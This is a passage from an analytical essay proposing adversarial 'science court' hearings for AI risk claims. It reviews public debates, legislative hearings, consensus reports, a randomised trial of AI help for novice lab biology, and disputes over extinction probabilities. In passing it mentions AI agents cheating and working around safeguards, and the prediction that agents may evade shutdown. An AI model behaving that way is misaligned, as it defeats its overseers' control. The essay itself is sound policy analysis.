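The best-known public debate on AI risk took place in Toronto in June 2023, at the Munk Debates. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who had found a flaw in the collider safety argument, spoke for it. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, spoke against it. About two thirds of the audience supported the motion before the debate, and support fell by a few percentage points afterwards. Under the series' rules, the side that gains votes wins, so the sceptics won.

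A swing that small is weak evidence of who had the better case. Ticket buyers are not a random sample, and a single yes-or-no vote cannot show which argument moved anyone. One listener could take "existential threat" to mean a 1% chance and another a 50% chance, so both could vote for the motion while disagreeing as much as Blake and Yael. The collaboration reduced this ambiguity by making everyone state a date, an outcome and a number.

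The before-and-after poll at Harvard in March 2026 measured opinion better because it asked for a probability, but Nate Soares faced a moderator instead of an opponent. One of the moderator's objections was that language models may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* offers this as a possible reason why no self-described expert became more worried. The share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimates rose from 17% to 28%, which might not have happened if an expert had been there to answer Soares.

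Tegmark and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, questioned each other directly in a podcast debate in late 2025. They debated whether to ban superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until scientists agree that it will be safe and the public wants it. The host's transcript, Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, shows how the debate changed both positions. Ball objected that no law could define superintelligence without also banning useful systems. Tegmark answered that the law need not define it, and could instead require companies to show independent experts that a system would not cause certain harms. Ball pointed out that this was a licensing scheme and no longer a ban.

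Ball then said that companies are already liable for harm they cause through gross negligence. Tegmark asked whom they would pay if everyone were dead, and Ball conceded that liability does not work for such cases. But he said he had not seen persuasive evidence of how extinction would happen. Within about twenty minutes, questioning had narrowed the argument from a slogan to two disputes, over whether a regulator could stay within its remit and whether anyone had described a believable route to extinction. A panel of judges could assess the second dispute, but the first is mostly a prediction about politics.

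The same exchange also shows that live questioning can miss factual errors. To illustrate drug regulation, Tegmark said that thalidomide, a pill for morning sickness, had caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. The drug harmed some 10,000 babies worldwide, and very few of them were American, because the Food and Drug Administration had refused to approve it. The true story would have supported Tegmark's argument better. Like Olney with the hamburger figure in the aspartame hearing, Ball had a reason to challenge the number but did not do so in his reply.

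### Witnesses before legislators

Legislators have heard many of the same experts, but witnesses at a legislative hearing do not cross-examine each other. They sit at one table, read prepared statements and answer the members, who usually have a few minutes each and can choose what to ask. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) covers an October 2026 hearing where the New York City Council heard from people who worked at AI companies or had recently left them. Insiders can put warnings on the record at such a hearing, but nobody is obliged to answer them.

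At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, one witness's challenge drew a fuller answer from another than a senator's question had. Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he had once called superhuman AI perhaps the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal guessed that Altman had been thinking of jobs, and asked for his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told the senators that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that it mattered to find out what was. Altman then said he feared the industry could cause significant harm to the world.

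Marcus could not ask Altman the question himself, so he had to persuade a senator that Altman had not answered it. An opposing case manager in a science court would have asked it directly, then followed up on what kind of harm Altman meant, how it would happen and how likely it was, none of which he had to specify.

Hearings of this kind show what witnesses are willing to say in public and what worries the politicians, but little about why the witnesses disagree, because no witness has to explain which step in another's argument is wrong.

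### Reports that experts write together

Governments have put most of their effort into shared reports. At the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, they commissioned what is now called the International AI Safety Report. According to Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, 96 experts led by Bengio wrote the report, with advisers nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD. The writers also use work that has not been peer-reviewed, and choose sources by their originality, influence, and openness about methods and opposing views.

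Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, calls the International AI Safety Report, led by Bengio, the best available synthesis of evidence for AI policy. He also argues that synthesizing evidence is different from forming a consensus, and that no institution does the latter for AI. On loss of human control, the 2025 edition reported that some experts considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it had a modest likelihood but deserved attention because it would be so severe. This is accurate, but a legislator learns from it that experts disagree, not how LeCun would answer Bengio's best argument. A consensus report on the reactor dispute at Idaho Falls would have had the same limitation.

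Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, to try out ways of reaching consensus, with time set aside for debate. His model is the UN's climate panel. The panel's authors meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement by discussion instead of voting. When they cannot agree, they describe the rival interpretations, attach dissenting comments and use standard phrases that stand for ranges of probability.

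Using the climate panel's standard likelihood phrases for AI risk would do harm by hiding disagreement. On the panel's scale, "unlikely" means anything from 0 to 33%, which covers both the sceptics' closing median of 0.12% and the concerned group's 20%. The two groups could sign the same sentence even though their estimates differ by a factor of more than 160. The dissenting comments would be more useful than these phrases, provided that dissenters gave their probability estimates.

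The United Nations set up its International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and chose the members in February 2026. At an event during the General Assembly in September, a reporter asked about Jacob Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, answered that "investing in fear is not that helpful". The journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, said people had for too long treated the risk either as the end of everything or as unimportant, when the truth was more nuanced.

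Neither remark addresses whether Coxon was right. A warning can be both frightening and correct, and Barral's employer builds the systems in question, so a listener might reasonably want her to answer questions from someone like Coxon. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, distinguished what scientists know about AI risks from what they can plausibly extrapolate, and said that experts still disagree about the extrapolations. The institute's collaboration supports him, since both groups knew the same facts about existing systems and still disagreed widely at the end.

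Bengio led the International AI Safety Report, now helps to lead the UN panel, and argued for one side in Toronto. Kantrowitz's rules would have made him choose between judging and arguing. Having 96 authors limits what any one of them can slip into the report, and few people know the subject as well as Bengio does. But a sceptic who thinks he has tilted the text can only publish a reply, which he is free to ignore.

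## Which AI risk claims a hearing could decide

The engineer Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea of building machines molecule by molecule, was an early admirer of Kantrowitz's rule that judges should not also be advocates. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he warned that self-copying machines and advanced AI could be dangerous, and he wanted governments to have a better way to establish the technical facts. Drawing on Kantrowitz, he proposed "fact forums", in which each side would list the factual claims it thought mattered most, in order of importance, and questioning would start at the top of the lists. A referee would look for wording that both sides could accept, and a technical panel would write an opinion on the claims still in dispute. Ranking the claims makes it harder for a side to spend the hearing on small points it is sure to win.

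Nobody seems to have published a detailed proposal for a science court on AI risk between 2023 and October 2026. Bommasani's plan for NeurIPS comes closest, but it would end in a statement of shared views instead of a judgement between two sides. The Regulatory Review's *Use Specialized Juries in AI Litigation* recommends juries of experts and professional peers, but for lawsuits. Two writers in Lawfare want AI companies to set up internal courts, but these would interpret the rules that the companies' models follow, not rule on risk.

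People worried about AI have also sought public exchanges with sceptics. The AI safety company Conjecture announced *a standing offer for public debates on AI*, and a commenter replied that many things sound good in a debate but break down under careful analysis. In *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk*, a self-described outsider proposed that a leading safety researcher work with someone who thinks the risk is small, so that others could see exactly where they disagree.

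### Three kinds of claim

One argument about AI risk can contain claims that judges would have to treat very differently. Koçak and colleagues broke down the investor Marc Andreessen's case that fears of a superintelligence destroying humanity are unfounded speculation. One premise, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, is a rule about how to treat evidence, so the judges would have to strike it from a list of factual statements. Another is that people who fear catastrophe contradict themselves by imagining a system that could destroy the world but could also be derailed by a bug or a blindly followed rule. The opposing case manager could answer this in a few minutes by saying whether those people do imagine such a system.

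Claims about measured facts of present systems best suit a hearing, although they often need rewording. *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, an October 2026 editorial by Bloomberg's editors in The Korea Times, attributes recent "rogue" AI incidents less to new capabilities than to flaws in oversight and engineering. But an incident can have both causes, since a hole in a test environment matters only if the system inside can find it. A referee could split the claim into two that can be tested separately. Engineers could check whether the incident still happens with standard controls in place, and whether an older model does the same thing in the original environment.

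Conditional predictions state what will happen if something else does, for instance that AI agents will evade shutdown if developers give them a certain amount of freedom. Judges cannot decide such a claim at the hearing, but they can require both sides to state what result would count against them and by what date, then reconvene when that date arrives. The wording of a prediction matters as much as the wording of a claim about present facts. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, describe a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. More than 1,300 forecasters collectively put the chance at 96%, but the question defined a match by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the forecast but think it means little for policy.

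Officials most want judges to settle the overall probability of catastrophe, which is the claim judges are least able to settle. It is hard to estimate for the same reasons as Weinberg's reactor accident, and it also depends on how people respond to the risk. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay compared it with the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, which astronomers can calculate by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because there is no AI without human action, and companies already work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful. Before experts could testify about the probability, someone would have to choose which laws and precautions to assume, which is a policy decision.

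### Do AI models help novices do laboratory biology?

James Martin's *The Proposed “Science Court”*, a defence of the 1976 plan, used an imagined case to show how the court would work. The question of whether AI models help untrained people do the laboratory work needed to make a virus now has enough evidence for a similar exercise. Suppose a legislature has to decide whether companies may release models without the filters that block dangerous biological questions. One case manager might lead a group of biosecurity researchers who think the models help, and the other a group of developers who think they help little more than a web search does. The judges might be a statistician who runs medical trials, a psychologist who studies how people learn manual skills and a biologist who works on neither viruses nor AI.

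The main evidence would be a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience were given 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI, but no biology teaching. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type not known to cause disease. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the other group (6.6%) completed all three.

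Both case managers would probably accept these statements:

- In the trial, 4 of 77 people with AI and 5 of 76 without it completed the three core tasks.
- Chance could easily produce a difference of that size.
- If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.
- The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and the participants did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project.

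The developers' case manager might want to say that AI does not help novices, but the third statement rules that out. The biosecurity side also could not claim that the trial had shown a danger. The agreed list would therefore already correct the two most likely headlines about the trial.

The argument would start with the claim that mid-2025 models gave novices a modest advantage. The biosecurity side would point out that the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps, that 68.8% of that group grew cells successfully compared with 55.3% of the others, and that a statistical model combining all the tasks estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4.

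The developers' side would answer that the same people took all the steps in order, so a group that starts ahead tends to stay ahead, and leading on 21 of 22 steps is much weaker evidence than 21 separate experiments. The researchers also decided on the combined estimate after seeing how few people had finished, and its range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes no effect. The developers might add that the result for growing cells is statistically significant only among people who attended nearly every session. This last objection is weaker because 64 people in each group met that standard, so uneven dropout probably did not create the difference. A fair finding would be that, for those models used by those people, a small benefit is more likely than not and a very large one is unlikely.

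*Would newer models help more?* The case managers would fight hardest over this question because it matters most to the legislature. The participants with AI did badly at assembling DNA partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents. Hong and colleagues note that newer, specialised biology models make far fewer such errors. On the other side, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model, apparently because people learn a technique better by watching it than by reading about it. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Specialists and superforecasters surveyed for the trial had expected AI to raise the success rate from 12% to 27%, so the developers could fairly ask why the judges should trust similar predictions about the next model.

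The judges would list some questions as unanswered. One is how much the models of October 2026 help, since no comparable trial of them appears to be public. Another is how often a novice with a year, some money and AI would complete a whole project, including getting the materials. Researchers could investigate both with harmless organisms. Whether anyone will attempt such a project with a dangerous organism is trans-scientific, because it depends on what a few people decide to do.

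The judges could also recommend research, such as a larger trial. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate with AI. That is more than three times as many participants as Hong and colleagues had, and each would spend eight weeks in a laboratory. A legislature might reasonably fund this. A trial could instead compare how far people get, which would take fewer participants, but the two sides would still disagree about whether getting further without finishing matters.

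### Whether extinction probabilities are evidence

The biology question can be reduced to a list of checkable statements because someone ran an experiment. No experiment has measured the probability of extinction, and the two sides disagree about whether judges should hear estimates of it at all. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do, but there are none of AI causing extinction or anything much like it. The second is to calculate from a theory, as astronomers do when they extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to the frequency of large ones, but there is no such theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They think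 these numbers should carry no weight in policy, because governments owe people reasons when they restrict what they may do.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions does little to justify trust in their estimates for very unlikely events. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true chance of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Only about one event in a hundred has a true chance that low, so their forecasts rarely differ, and when they do, the difference hardly affects their scores. Because luck also affects scores, being 95% sure of telling the two apart would take about 100 million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and a trillion under another.

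The thought experiment exaggerates the problem because it assumes the two forecasters predict different events. If they predicted the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and the first scoring rule would separate them after roughly 100,000 events, or 1,000 if every event had a true chance below 1%. But nobody has a record like that on AI, so although a track record can show who understands how fast AI is improving, it cannot show whether someone who says 1% should have said one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that superforecasters deserve more trust than AI experts, which looks less convincing now that the superforecasters have proved less accurate than the experts on AI progress.

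Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defended numerical estimates of AI risk. She disclosed that she worked at Metaculus, which publishes such forecasts. She argued that everyone who makes policy already has a view of the risk, and that words such as "negligible" hide it. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, commentators wrote that the invasion would or would not happen, while the combined Metaculus forecast rose from 34% in mid-December to 70% two weeks before the attack. The example shows that a group of forecasters can follow events well. It is weak evidence that they can forecast human extinction, because they could draw on many past invasions but have no past human extinction to learn from.

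Her better argument is that numbers let people find out what they disagree about. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, but gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the estimate to one in a thousand if that happened. These figures contradict each other. A 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand implies a current risk of at least one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's figure. Hickman seems not to have noticed, but an opposing case manager could find the error because she wrote the numbers down. The sceptic would then have to raise the original estimate or admit that the attack would worry them less than they said.

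So judges could hear these probabilities without certifying any of them. They could report whether each witness's figures are consistent and which assumptions produce them, which is about what the judges' odds achieved in the COVID-19 debate. That would not satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor, who fear that officials turn numbers back into vague impressions. But their own position has a gap. They say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, and promise to argue for this in a later essay. In a hearing, they would have to answer a question one reader asked, which was how anyone could be confident about that while holding that nobody can estimate the risk.

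### Waiting for scientists to agree

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is much more worried about extinction than Narayanan and Kapoor, has some sympathy for their argument. *Science and speculation* (Cotra 2026) compares science with a court. A court excludes rumours about where the defendant was, even though a rumour is some evidence, because a system that admitted them would be easier to abuse. Similarly, scientists hold back from claims that no experiment or replication supports. This caution can delay agreement. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and by her account a scientific consensus took about eighty years to form. Cotra still thinks that if governments relaxed their standards of evidence, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to pass sensible AI laws.

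She thinks this caution could be fatal with AI, and her example is a trial at her own organisation. In 2025 METR reported that AI tools from early that year seemed to make experienced programmers a little slower. When her colleagues tried to repeat the trial with tools from late 2025, the design failed because programmers dropped out or changed which tasks they submitted to avoid working without AI. Researchers could no longer use the experiment to measure how much the tools had improved.

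Cotra still thinks scientists might agree on enough to justify technical standards in time, though she does not say how likely this is. AI systems are now in wide public use, so researchers have thousands of examples of agents cheating and working around safeguards. Rapid development makes studies obsolete, but it also produces new evidence. Agreement is most plausible on claims about what systems do, which researchers can observe, and least plausible on extinction, where experts who shared all the evidence for eight weeks in 2023 disagreed about as much afterward as before.

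Cotra's comparison with courts leaves out Martin's point that scientists can wait for an answer when officials cannot. During the wait, the judges of a science court could keep her distinction by labelling each statement as established or speculative, and they could hear speculative arguments without having to accept or exclude them. They could not speed up the research, so if the only trial on a question used last year's models, they would still have only that trial to consider.

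### Getting the evidence into the room

AI companies hold much of the evidence a hearing would need. They test models before release, keep records of what their agents did, and know which safeguards they switched off. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* describes the same difficulty with colliders, where the scientists running an experiment could control how everyone else framed its safety. Independent checking would help, but there is little of it. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers on AI alignment and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or external attack testing of its main claim. The sample is small and only one person read the papers, but he calculates that the true share of papers citing such checks is unlikely to be above 28%.

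In the vaccine court, only one side had seen some of the laboratory records. A hearing on AI would face the same problem, so it would need rules for sharing data in advance. Bloomberg's editors want Congress to require companies to disclose dangerous capabilities and safety incidents confidentially. That would inform the government, but outside case managers could not question evidence they were not allowed to read. Some of the evidence is also dangerous to publish, since a full account of how a model helped someone make a pathogen would help others make one. Navaie proposes several levels of disclosure and a procedure for deciding who may see hazardous findings. A science court could do something similar by showing the data to both case managers in closed sessions and omitting it from the public report. The public would then have to take part of the finding on trust, which Kantrowitz wanted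 to avoid.

The trial of novices shows that an arrangement of this kind can work. Hong and colleagues had a board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assess the ethical risks of publishing, and the board approved publication. Two of the trial's funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, each had a representative on that board. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the trial's design, but an opposing case manager should ask about their representatives on the board.

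Both sides may have reasons to avoid a hearing. Mazur noticed that whoever was winning the policy fight had to be pushed to take part, and a company that is allowed to release a model without a hearing has little to gain from letting rivals and critics question its tests. Critics might also stay away if they expect judges to find that a catastrophe is "not established", because they may prefer to keep giving warnings that nobody has ruled on. An open invitation to debate, such as Conjecture's, does not remove either side's reason for staying away.

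A government could appoint a case manager for an absent side, but that person would have only published evidence to work with. It would do better to give each side a reason to attend. Searle had one because it needed FDA approval. If a regulator blocked a model's release until the judges had reported, the developer would attend and want a quick hearing, and the critics would attend because the result would matter. But the regulator would need a law giving it that power, and the companies would fight the law before any hearing on the facts.

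### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof would decide close cases here too, as it did for the aspartame board. In the biology trial of 153 people, the two groups did about equally well on the main outcome, but the trial could not rule out a doubling. Developers would therefore fail if they had to show that their models give novices no substantial help, and those who want restrictions would fail if they had to show that the models do help.

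Each side argues that the other should bear the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on those who want to restrict freedom, because the restriction is certain and the danger is not. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) places it on developers, who must show that their technology is safe when they deploy it and for as long as it operates. Navaie agrees for catastrophic failures and says more severe harms should require stronger evidence. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that the bar for dismissing the risk should be very high, because wrongly dismissing a catastrophe would do far more harm than wrongly preparing for one.

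Without limits, the last argument would let anyone stop an experiment by inventing a large enough disaster, which the German constitutional court refused to allow. The argument is stronger when evidence supports the danger, and weaker when the precaution means giving up a great deal. Requiring a company to run one more trial before release is a small demand compared with the harm from an engineered epidemic, so it makes sense to put the burden of proof on the company there. It makes less sense when the policy is a ban on a whole line of research. The right burden therefore depends on the policy under discussion, and judges who may not discuss policy cannot choose it. If they are asked for a yes or no, whoever wrote the question has already chosen the burden for them. They could instead report how strong the evidence is in each direction and let the legislature decide how much it requires.

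### Two sides on stage, many views in the field

Giving two case managers equal time makes a field look evenly split, which was the problem in the Bendectin trials. AI researchers do disagree, but a two-sided hearing could still misrepresent their views. If Yampolskiy and LeCun argued the case, the judges would hear risk estimates of 99% and less than 1%. Nobody would represent the median respondent to the latest AI Impacts survey, whose estimate was 10% and who might also support different policies from either man.

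The obvious correction is to put the survey results among the agreed statements. Narayanan and Kapoor would object, since they think officials should ignore polls that add up researchers' guesses, and the survey's low response rate supports their objection. *AI Risk Skepticism* adds from the opposite camp that facts "are not subject to a vote". Both are good reasons not to use the survey to settle the probability of extinction, but it could still show the judges how unusual each witness's opinion is. A third case manager who argued for a moderate risk would help more, because a moderate position has its own weak points. Someone who says 10% should have to explain why neither the arguments for 99% nor the sceptics' arguments persuade them.

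### Models that change during the hearing

A hearing on AI that took four months would often report on systems that companies had already replaced. The Cambridge board worked fast and still needed that long, and the aspartame board took more than five years to reach a hearing. The participants in the biology trial started work on 26 June 2025 with the best models available. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, before the trial was over, and Hong and colleagues let the AI group use it. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, and by October every company whose models they had tested had released newer ones.

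Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced models could do. A standing court could repeat the test with each generation of models and update the same list of statements, so that a new hearing would cover only what had changed. METR's experience suggests that the test may become harder to repeat, since people may refuse to work without AI once they depend on it. However, novices in a closed laboratory are easier to keep away from AI than professional programmers at their desks.

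Findings could stay useful longer if they explained why a model gives little help. "Claude Opus 4 gives novices little help" stops being useful when people stop using that model. A finding that "novices fail mainly at assembling DNA, and models that give wrong sequences do not help them with it" applies to any model, and an official can test next year's model for that error in an afternoon. If the new model doesn't make the error, the old finding is no longer reassuring, and the official knows which part of the trial to run again.
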